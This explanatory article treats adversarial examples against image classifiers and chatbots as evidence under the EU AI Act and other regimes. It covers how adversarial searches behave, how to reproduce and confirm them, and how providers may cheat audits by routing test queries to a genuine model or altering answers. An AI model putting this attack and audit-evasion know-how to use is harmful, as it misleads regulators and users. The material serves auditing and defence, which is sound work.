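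Once begun, the evaluation covers every obligation under the Act that applies to the system. The European Commission's *Article 74* entitles the authority to the provider's documentation and its training, validation and test data, if necessary through a programming interface. The authority can also use Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, which lets inspectors obtain samples of a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. Article 74 lets them do this remotely. For an online system, that could mean opening an ordinary customer account and repeating the researcher's queries, so that the provider could not correct the outputs only for inspectors.

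The authority can demand source code only if two conditions hold. The code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the requirements, and testing, auditing and checks based on the provider's data and documentation must have been exhausted or proved insufficient. An authority that has already confirmed 60 witnesses might struggle to show that it needs the code to assess the same point, though this would be easier for one whose searches have failed.

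Source code may also be the wrong thing to ask for, because it describes a neural network's structure and training, while the network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are usually in a separate file. Annex VII mentions the trained model and its parameters, but the source-code rule in Article 74 does not. An authority that wants to run a verifier would have to argue that "source code" includes the weights, or get them under its general power to request technical information.

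If the authority finds a breach, it must require the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a period it sets. The limit is 15 working days, or less if product law sets a shorter one. That leaves little time to train a more robust model, especially since a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. The provider might first have to add a filter, restrict who can send pictures, or switch the system off.

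If the provider does not act, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified across the EU. Medical devices and other Section A products instead follow the procedures in their own product laws, if those procedures offer equivalent protection.

### Chatbots and the general-purpose models behind them

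National authorities do most of the enforcement of the Act, but Parliament and Council gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, such as a company's own chatbot. The AI Office may open an investigation when it has "reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance", and it may use its powers after a complaint even before that. It can order a company to provide access to its system and explain it, and may appoint outside experts and auditors. A national authority that suspects an infringement can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the Office must answer within four months.

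The company can end the investigation by offering commitments, which the AI Office may make binding. For a fragile model, these might include a target vulnerability rate and regular tests. The AI Office could reopen the case if the company broke its commitments or had given misleading information, and a new set of witnesses could be evidence of either.

Separate duties apply to the general-purpose models themselves. Models with systemic risk, such as a risk to democratic processes or public security, must meet extra requirements, including model evaluation and risk assessment (European Parliament Members' Research Service, 2026). Article 55 requires their providers to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. An altered photograph that makes a chatbot describe the wrong scene would be relevant to these duties only if the same weakness contributed to a systemic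 risk.

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate such a model itself to judge compliance when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It may ask for access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. Unlike national authorities, the AI Office does not have to exhaust testing before it asks for source code.

### What US law asks for

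The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 sets no robustness standards for companies, so a company does not violate it even if its model fails every adversarial test. Some technical papers nevertheless cite it next to the EU Act as though both set such standards. The US Act coordinates federal research and authorises the standards agency NIST to support *voluntary* standards for trustworthy AI. The possible subjects it lists for these standards include the ability of AI systems to withstand unexpected inputs and adversarial attacks.

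The Act also required NIST to develop a voluntary risk management framework, which NIST published in 2023. Organisations that follow the framework evaluate and document the security and resilience of their AI systems, but choose their own tests and decide how much risk to accept. A proof of non-robustness could show that an organisation had done the evaluation or documentation badly or ignored a result. It could show a breach only if a contract or another law made the framework binding.

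Some US laws for particular products are stricter. Since 2023, makers of medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a reasonable assurance that the devices are secure. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices lists model evasion, which includes adversarial examples, among the threats to consider. A witness could therefore lead the FDA to question an application, though the FDA has set no radius either.

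The law against deceptive advertising applies more widely and doesn't depend on any technical standard. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused IntelliVision, a maker of face-recognition software, of making several unsupported claims, including that a photograph or video could not fool its system. The FTC did not need to produce a successful attack, because US advertising law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim when it makes the claim. A witness would be even stronger evidence against a claim that nobody can fool a system.

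### Where a successful attack already decides the outcome

Security evaluators have dealt with the same problem for decades, since an attacker can break almost any product given enough time and money. Under the Common Criteria, an international framework for certifying products such as smart cards and firewalls, they address it by grading how much effort an attack takes. The manufacturer states what the product protects, the environment it is meant for, and the level at which it should be tested. The evaluator then attacks the product to test those claims.

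In the framework's general scoring table, an attack earns points for the time it takes, the attacker's expertise, any inside knowledge of the product, the difficulty of getting access to it, and the equipment. Some products, including smart cards, have their own tables. The easiest successful attack determines the result:

| Points for the easiest attack | Attackers the product withstands | Highest level it can pass |
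|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | None of the rated levels | None |
| 10–13 | Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Enhanced-basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

Suppose a face-recognition login is open to any customer online. A proficient attacker with an ordinary computer and public information finds a way past it within a day. The attack scores 3 points for expertise and none for anything else, so the product fails even the lowest level. Now suppose the same model controls a supervised gate. The attack takes an expert (6 points) up to a month (4 points), and access to the gate is moderately difficult (4 points). The total is 14, so the evaluator would record the weakness, but this attack would not stop the gate from passing at AVA_VAN.3.

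Under this system, a witness counts if the attack defeats a protection the manufacturer has claimed, in the environment the manufacturer has described, with no more effort than the chosen level allows. Lying within some radius is not sufficient. An assessor of AI systems could likewise report the number of queries, the time and the type of access. The number of queries alone would not be enough, because 10,000 queries take minutes through an open interface and may be impossible at a guarded gate.

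Evaluators also get more access at the higher levels. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, they can study the product's design and implementation, such as source code, while looking for weaknesses. A notified body under the AI Act has to exhaust its other options before it gets access to the trained model.

Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme can create a presumption that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The presumption extends only to the requirements the certificate covers, and applies only once the Commission has published the scheme's reference for this purpose. The EU has had a scheme based on the Common Criteria since 2024. A certificate for a camera's encryption and software updates would not cover adversarial examples, so an assessor should check what the manufacturer claimed before accepting the certificate as an answer to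 a witness of non-robustness.

Tests of biometric systems against spoofing rely on rates. A spoofer might hold a printed photograph, a video or a mask up to a face-recognition camera. ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines how laboratories test such attacks and report the results. One of its main measures is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine, which laboratories report separately for each type of fake. If none of 100 printed photographs gets through but 30 of 100 masks do, the 15% average would hide how well the masks work.

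The standard leaves the pass mark to whoever uses the results. Google's requirements for Android phones, for example, allow spoofs to succeed at most 7% of the time for the strongest class of biometric unlocking and 20% for the middle class. The mask result would exceed both limits. One successful mask in 100 would be within them, so a single witness settles little here, as under the AI Act.

Even with a fixed limit, the test must specify whether statistical uncertainty counts for or against the manufacturer. If 10 of 150 masks succeed, the observed rate is 6.7%, just under the 7% limit, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 11%. The phone passes if only the observed rate is compared with the limit, but fails if the manufacturer must prove that the true rate is below 7%.

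Common Criteria and biometric testing both settle questions before the test that the AI Act leaves open until afterwards. A Common Criteria evaluator knows which protections to attack and how much effort an attack can take before it no longer counts. A biometric laboratory knows which fakes to try and how to count successes, and its client knows the limit on successes. An assessor who fools a high-risk AI system has to argue that the attacker is realistic, the effort is low enough, and the success rate and harm are high enough to matter, unless the provider has already committed itself on these points.

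### When a proof shows a breach, and who must prove what

A proof comes closest to showing a breach when it contradicts a level stated in the instructions for use. In the stadium example, a promise of at most 40% would be wrong, whatever level would have been appropriate. The provider can still challenge the evidence, for instance by disputing how the assessor sampled the photographs, but it can't rely on the vagueness of Article 15.

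A proof can also reveal that the provider took no measures. If the authority finds no test against adversarial examples in the technical documentation and no attempt to detect them, it then has to show that measures were appropriate for this system. An attack that needs few resources and has a harmful result would make that easy to show. For a system whose inputs no outsider can alter, the same witness might prove nothing about compliance.

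Once a harmonised standard on Article 15 exists, a provider that follows it can rely on the presumption of conformity, which makes the authority's case harder. The authority then has to show that the provider applied the standard badly or that the system falls short of Article 15 despite following the standard. Article 79 also covers the possibility that the standard itself is deficient. A set of witnesses that a whole industry's standard tests had missed would be good evidence of that.

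In other cases, a proof serves only to open an inquiry, so the researcher must give the authority enough reason to investigate but does not have to establish a breach. The provider must then demonstrate, on a reasoned request from the authority, that its system meets the requirements. A provider that has tested only with random noise will find it hard to answer a counterexample.

The burden moves again, to the authority, if it wants to order a correction or impose a fine. It must state the exact grounds for its decision and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. The AI Office must first send the company its preliminary findings. A witness is easier to use as evidence at that point, because with a statistical result the authority must also defend the sample.

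Under Article 82, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require the provider to remove that risk. The authority could therefore require a change because of a witness with dangerous consequences, even if the provider had met every standard.

A finding of breach may help people harmed by the system. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under it, a court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. A patient misdiagnosed by a fooled diagnostic system would still have to prove the injury and, normally, that the defect caused it. A witness that an assessor found in a laboratory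 would not show that anyone had altered that patient's scan.

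## What makes a proof of non-robustness hold up as evidence?

A provider can contest a witness on the facts alone. It can say that the altered picture doesn't fool its model, that the assessor tested a different model, that no attacker would make such a change, or that it has since fixed the problem. The assessor has to collect most of the evidence against these objections during the test, because the model may have changed by the time of a dispute.

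### "We cannot reproduce it"

The direct answer is to send x′ to the model again while the provider watches. But a tiny difference in the file or its preparation can change the label, so the assessor should record:

- x and x′, saved in a format that loses nothing, such as PNG
- the norm, the distance and the scale of the pixel values
- the model's name and version, the interface and account, and the time of each query
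- every step that changed the picture before the model received it, such as resizing or compression
- the complete raw responses, including any scores
- the search software, its version and its settings

The scale matters because programs prepare pictures differently. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) lists three formulas that common ImageNet software applies to a brightness value i between 0 and 255: i/255 − 0.5, 2i/255 − 1, and i minus an average. A change of eight brightness steps is a distance of 0.031 under the first formula, 0.063 under the second and 8 under the third.

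Saving a picture can undo an adversarial example. Many searches treat brightness as a continuous number, but an 8-bit file stores only whole steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039. Suppose a value starts at 120/255 and the search raises it by 0.0015. That is about 0.4 of a step, so the file stores 120 again. If the search raised every value by 0.0015, the saved x′ would be identical to x, even if the unrounded version had fooled the model.

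Bu and colleagues ran 20 published tools, converted the results to whole brightness steps and tested them again. Fourteen tools lost some of their successes, and eight lost more than half. These five searches all ran on ImageNet pictures:

| Search | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| C&W (white-box) | 100% | 10% |
| Boundary Attack (hard labels) | 100% | 28% |
| NES-PGD (soft labels) | 100% | 53% |
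| GenAttack (soft labels) | 100% | 91% |
| BIM (white-box) | 100% | 100% |

BIM lost nothing to rounding because it moves in whole steps. Searches for the smallest possible change are more vulnerable because they tend to stop just across the border between two labels, where a slight shift can restore the correct label. Carlini and Wagner, who designed C&W, discussed this problem in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They counted only examples that still worked after rounding and, where necessary, repaired an example by changing one pixel value at a time.

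Providers can't rely on rounding as a defence, though. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reduced pictures to far fewer brightness levels before classifying them, and with 20 levels the adversarial changes still worked.

Rounding can also push a change past the radius. A radius of 0.03 is 7.65 steps, so a change of 7.6 steps is allowed, but it rounds up to 8 steps, which is outside the radius. The assessor should therefore round first, then query the saved file and measure its distance from x.

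Compression does similar damage. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) altered pictures of cats so that a classifier would label them as dogs, then applied JPEG compression, which many websites use on uploads. Very few examples from the SimBA and SimBA-DCT searches still worked, whereas most of those from the ECLIPSE search lost little of their effect. If a provider's claim concerns its website, the assessor has to send x′ through the website, because an interface that skips the compression may return a different result.

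### When the same input gets different answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and some image classifiers add random noise as a defence. The same x′ may then fool the model on one query but not the next. A single wrong answer shows that the model can fail on x′, but not how often.

If a model answers x′ wrongly in five out of five queries, the Clopper–Pearson bound gives 95% confidence that it fails on x′ more than half the time. At the same confidence, showing a failure rate of at least 90% takes 29 wrong answers out of 29, and showing at least 99% takes 299 out of 299. If the model gives 70 wrong answers in 100, its failure rate is at least 61%. These must be new queries, since the assessor chose x′ because the model had already failed on it.

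The original input x also needs repeated queries and a confidence bound, because the model may sometimes get it wrong too. Suppose the model is wrong in 5 of 100 queries on x and 40 of 100 on the altered input x′. With 95% confidence that both bounds hold, its error rate is at most 11.3% on x and at least 30.3% on x′, so the alteration raises the error rate.

Language-model interfaces often let users reduce randomness with a temperature setting, but the same prompt can get different answers even at temperature zero. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) sent short prompts three times each to 131 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models. At 78% of the endpoints, they found at least one prompt whose answer varied at temperature zero. They attribute this to the limited precision of computer arithmetic and to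 variation in how servers process requests.

Repeated queries can also return identical answers because of caching, in which a service reuses stored answers. 29 identical wrong answers may then amount to a single draw. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) note in *Model Equality Testing* that the provider Fireworks AI disclosed a form of caching. An assessor should ask the provider to switch off caching for the confirmation. If that isn't possible, the assessor should make the queries on different days and state that they may not be independent.

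### "That was another model"

If x′ still fools the current model, it doesn't matter which model the assessor tested. If x′ no longer works, the assessor needs evidence of what changed, and the version name may not provide it. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes at 8 of them. In one case, the hosting company's public changelog confirmed that the company, Together AI, had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

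Gao and colleagues devised a statistical test of whether an interface serves a particular language model. The tester sends the same prompts to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model, or uses answers saved from the interface at an earlier date. The test then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt position by position and counts the matches. If both sets come from the same model, two answers from different sets should match about as often as two from the same set. The test statistic is

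(average matches within set A) + (average matches within set B) − 2 × (average matches between A and B).

To find out whether the result is larger than chance would produce, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the result each time.

Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each. It detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model with a median probability of 77.4%, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. In the summer of 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

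Chauvin and colleagues made such monitoring much cheaper by using only prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to start the answer. Even a tiny change to the model tends to make one of them clearly more likely, so the answer stops varying. Their method finds these prompts by trial, samples each one 50 times as a reference, and later takes three samples from each of five prompts. They estimate that hourly checks on the endpoints they monitored cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

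The same idea works for an image classifier. A hard-label search gives the assessor hundreds of pictures near the border between two labels, where an update is most likely to change the label. If an update changes 1% of the labels on ordinary pictures, the assessor needs about 300 saved ordinary pictures for a 95% chance of noticing. If it changes 20% of the labels on pictures near the border, 14 of those are enough for the same chance.

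A test that detects a difference is good evidence that the model has changed, but finding no difference doesn't prove that the model is the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test on unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and warns that passing it does not certify that a service is faithful. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the text of original models from that of compressed copies, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

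### What if the provider recognises the assessor?

Cai and colleagues also describe a provider that recognises standard test prompts and sends only those to the genuine model, while other customers get a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents an identity test that avoids recognisable query patterns for this reason. A search for adversarial examples is harder to disguise because its queries are so similar to one another.

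This kind of deception casts doubt on a clean result or a low vulnerability rate, but not on a witness. The assessor should send at least some queries from an ordinary customer account, which also stops the provider from saying that the assessor's account was connected to an experimental version.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculated how few answers a provider may need to change to mislead an audit. Their example is a fairness audit, which checks whether a model gives favourable answers to two groups at similar rates. With 400 queries split equally between the groups, changing two answers is enough to hide a difference of one percentage point.

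One defence is to include canaries, queries whose honest answers the auditor already knows, for instance from an ordinary account. If the provider changes m of n answers and the auditor has k canaries, the chance of catching at least one change is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k,

where q is the probability that the provider can't tell a canary from the other queries. With 20 perfectly hidden canaries, the auditor would catch two changes in 400 only 9.5% of the time, but 40 changes 88% of the time.

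Godinot and colleagues therefore propose a protocol that forces a cheating provider to change more answers. The provider labels a long list of inputs, and the auditor uses a cryptographic method called private information retrieval to read some of the answers without revealing which. If the auditor reads 100 answers from a list of 1,000, the provider would have to falsify about 120 answers in the list for about 12 of those 100 to be false.

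An assessor can't run a whole search this way, because most searches use each answer to choose the next query. But the protocol could confirm a finished set of witnesses hidden in a longer list. The rest of the list would have to include altered pictures that don't fool the model, since *How stealthy is stealthy?* found that adversarial changes leave detectable traces in a picture's frequencies.

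Other researchers try to recognise false answers directly. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) compares a platform's answers with what the auditor already knows about likely answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) studies detectors trained to catch a developer who secretly returns the model's answer to a different input, but the models it uses are small simulated classifiers with only five input values.

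A provider could also run the model in trusted hardware, a protected part of a chip that can attest to which software is running. Cai and colleagues consider this a promising way to prove a model's identity, though it works only if the provider adopts it.

### "Nobody would make that change"

This objection can mean that the altered picture no longer shows the same thing, or that real attackers don't work like this.

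Few people would dispute an image's true label at a radius of 8/255, but they reasonably might at the larger distances in some black-box experiments. Contract and Conquer's hard-label examples on ImageNet with ResNet-50 have an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.153. A change of that size can turn a light area at 0.60 and a dark area at 0.30 into the same grey, so it can erase any detail whose light and dark parts differ by less than about 30% of the full brightness range.

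The assessor can test this by showing x′ to people who haven't seen x. If 19 out of 20 randomly chosen people call it a panda, the assessor can be 95% confident that at least 78% of the population they came from would too. If the group splits evenly between "panda" and "bear", the assessor should drop the picture, because a model can't be clearly wrong where people disagree. Using a smaller radius from the start is safer.

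The argument about real attackers goes back to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), by Gilmer and colleagues. They argue that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for the sake of security must offer at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply. A limit on the size of the change to an input often fails this test. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign doesn't need to make an imperceptible change to the sign, because they could cover it or knock it over.

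One reply, from Croce and colleagues, is that robustness to small changes is still necessary, because a model that fails on invisible changes is unlikely to be safe against an attacker who may also make visible ones. An easier attack makes the system even less secure, so its existence doesn't help the provider's case, though it may be a good reason to fix the easier problem first.

Gilmer and colleagues' objection doesn't apply when the assessor is refuting the provider's own claim. If the provider promised robustness at 8/255, it chose that standard itself, and a witness within that distance shows the promise was false for that picture. The objection is much stronger when the assessor claims the weakness could hurt someone. The assessor then has to explain who would attack, what they would gain and which parts of the input they control. A customer who uploads a photograph of a damaged car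 to an insurer controls every pixel, but a visitor walking past a stadium camera doesn't, so a witness that depends on exact pixel values may be useless at the stadium.

### Who decides that a chatbot has failed?

Errors are harder to establish for a language model than for an image classifier, because anyone can see whether a label is wrong, but someone has to judge whether a text gives dangerous instructions or contradicts a document. In large tests the judge is often another language model, so the provider can object that its judgment was wrong.

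Let p be the true share of failures, s the share of real failures that the judge flags, and f the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. The judge then flags a share

s × p + f × (1 − p)

of all answers. Since s can't exceed 1, the true share of failures is at least

(flagged share − f) / (1 − f).

Failures that the judge misses can only make this bound too low, so the assessor needs to worry mainly about false alarms.

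Suppose the judge flags 60 of 200 randomly sampled answers, or 30%. To measure f, people examine 200 acceptable answers of the same kind and find that the judge flagged 10 of them. After allowing for chance in both samples, the flagged share is at least about 24% and f is at most about 9%, with 95% confidence that both bounds hold. The model's failure rate is then at least 16%, roughly half the share the judge flagged.

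Having people read every flagged answer is often simpler. If they confirm 52 of the 60, the assessor can use 52 failures in 200 directly. The readers should work independently, using the same written definition of failure, and should not know which model produced each answer. If they disagree, the assessor can count only the answers that all of them consider failures.

Repeated attempts make false alarms much more common. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers and the search tries 20 variations of each request, a model that never fails would still appear to fail on 18% of requests. The problem gets worse if the judge's score guides the search, because the search then favors answers that the judge wrongly flags. The final verdict should come from people, or at least from a judge that was not used in the search.

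### "We have fixed that example"

A provider can quickly block x′ by adding it to a list of rejected pictures, but this doesn't block nearby pictures that the model also gets wrong. Suppose the wrong class leads by 0.2 at x′, and no score can change by more than 10 per unit of ℓ∞ distance. The model then gives the same wrong label to every picture closer than 0.01 to x′, which includes all pictures within two brightness steps of it. Even if x′ lies exactly on the edge of the radius in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, the assessor can move each value back towards the original by zero, one or two steps. This gives 3^3072 witnesses including x′, a number with 1,466 digits.

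An assessor who doesn't know the slope limit can test the region by sampling it. If the repaired model still misclassifies all of 100 random variations of x′, the assessor can be 95% confident that it misclassifies at least 97% of such variations. The misclassified distributions described earlier serve the same purpose.

Sampling around x′ shows whether the provider has repaired one region, but other pictures may have the same weakness. In the earlier example, the assessor found witnesses for 60 of 100 randomly drawn pictures and concluded that at least 51.3% of the collection was vulnerable. If the collection contains 10,000 pictures and the provider repairs only those 60, the vulnerability rate falls by just 0.6 percentage points. A new random sample of 100 would show that the rate is still high. If the assessor finds witnesses for 55 of those pictures, the rate is still at least 46%, above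 the contract's limit of 40%.

A company that can see what its regulator checks may be tempted to fix only that. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta reportedly tracked their search terms, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found, instead of introducing systematic checks.

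*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) studies the reverse case, in which a platform changes its model but keeps the same answers to the auditor's earlier questions. It defines an audit as manipulation-proof if no such change can greatly alter the property the auditor measured. For a flexible model, an audit that relies on correct answers to 60 old witnesses is far from manipulation-proof.

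A low count in the new sample is encouraging, but the repair may only have made adversarial examples harder for one kind of search to find, as several published defences did. The assessor should therefore also try a different kind.

### Requirements for a robustness audit

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) turns many of these precautions into general requirements. It calls them meta-requirements because they specify what any auditing method should cover without prescribing the method. There are 44: 16 on people and governance, 23 on the work of the audit, and 5 on qualities such as cost and adaptability.

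Several bear directly on a provider's objections:

- **Records.** The auditor states which tools, versions and settings they used, where the data came from and how it was processed, and the conditions needed to reproduce the result. Logs cover inputs, outputs, errors and updates.
- **Labels.** The auditor checks the data for errors, including wrong reference labels.
- **Access.** The audit states what the auditor couldn't inspect and how this limits the conclusion.
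- **Independence.** The auditor discloses who selected and paid them, and whether they helped to build the system.
- **Repairs.** The auditor tests the system before and after a repair, and checks whether changes to the data have hidden old weaknesses or introduced new ones.
- **Reassessment.** The auditor tests again at planned intervals and after events such as retraining, a model update or the discovery of a new attack.

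To derive the requirements, Owotogbe and colleagues screened 2,890 records and kept 74 studies. They coded relevant passages and grouped similar ones to arrive at 43 requirements. They then invited 1,720 people with relevant experience, found on GitHub and LinkedIn, to rate each requirement from 1 to 5. Of the 143 who replied, 128 gave usable answers. About 81% of the 5,504 ratings were 4 or 5, and 41 of the 43 requirements met the study's threshold for strong support. A 44th requirement, on components from outside suppliers, came from two respondents' comments, so nobody rated it.

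The high ratings show that practitioners find the requirements sensible, which is unsurprising for statements such as "check the data for errors". They don't show that following the requirements leads to better audit conclusions, and Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits. They also limited their database searches to studies that mentioned both practitioners or similar groups and an interview or survey, which they recognise may have excluded relevant work. That probably helps to explain why the list covers documentation better than deception. No requirement specifically covers checking that the audited interface serves the same model that customers get, and none sets a radius, a sample size or a confidence level. An assessor can therefore use the list to find gaps in a report, but not to decide whether a model passes.

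### Reporting a flaw safely

An assessor with good evidence may still hesitate to report it. The provider's terms of service may forbid automated testing or training another model on its outputs, and a transfer-based search can involve both. The provider could close the assessor's account or sue. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

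*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman et al., 2025) proposes three changes to how flaws in general-purpose AI systems are reported. Outside testers would report flaws in a standard format and follow agreed rules of conduct. Providers would run programmes that accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect, because other providers' systems often have the same flaw, such as vulnerability to a particular adversarial image.

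Software security already has procedures for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under the EU's NIS 2 Directive, every member state must appoint a computer security team to coordinate disclosure, which can act as an intermediary between the finder and the manufacturer. The finder usually reports the vulnerability privately and publishes it only after the manufacturer has had time to fix it.

During that time the assessor can protect the evidence with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that nobody can feasibly reproduce with a different file. The assessor publishes the fingerprint of the test record immediately and the record itself later, and anyone can then confirm that the record hasn't changed. If the record is only a short prompt, the assessor should add random characters before hashing it, or others could guess prompts until one matched the fingerprint. But until the assessor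 publishes the record, the public has no reason to believe it contains a real witness.

### Proving a flaw without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof could provide that reason. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) describes it as a way to convince someone that a public statement is true without giving away anything else. Here x would be public, and the assessor would prove that

there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ that the model labels differently from x.

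Nobody else would learn x′. In 2023, researchers did something similar for ordinary software, using a system called Cheesecloth to produce zero-knowledge proofs of known vulnerabilities in older versions of the widely used programs OpenSSL and FFmpeg.

The proof has to cover the network's calculation, so whoever constructs it normally needs both x′ and the weights. When the model is private, a black-box assessor has only x′ and the provider has only the weights, so the provider has to cooperate. If the weights are public, the assessor can construct the proof alone.

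Researchers have so far built mostly for providers. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* shows how a company can prove that it owns a network. The company trains the network to give chosen wrong labels to a secret set of pictures, and can later prove that it does so without revealing the pictures. This is close to proving a flaw, except that the company planted the errors itself. *Certified but Private* (2026) presents PANDA, which lets a provider prove that its model is robust around an input while keeping the weights secret. The assessor wants to prove the opposite, and a provider's failure to produce a robustness proof wouldn't show that a witness exists.

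Systems that prove individual predictions are more useful to an assessor. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) covers zkCNN, for image networks, and zkGPT, for language models. Proving time has been a serious limitation. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by MobileNet, an image network designed to be small enough for phones.

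*NanoZK* (2026) describes a more recent system for language models. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, then proves that a given answer came from the model with that fingerprint. An auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the input can also be hidden if necessary.

If a provider routinely attached such proofs to its answers, it could no longer claim that a witness came from another model. For an image classifier, the assessor could add a proof that x′ lies within the radius, and so show a regulator that the flaw exists without publishing x′. The provider would still see x′, because NanoZK does not hide inputs from the company running the model. That matters little if the assessor plans to report the flaw to the provider, but an assessor who wants to keep x′ secret to test a later repair could not use this method.
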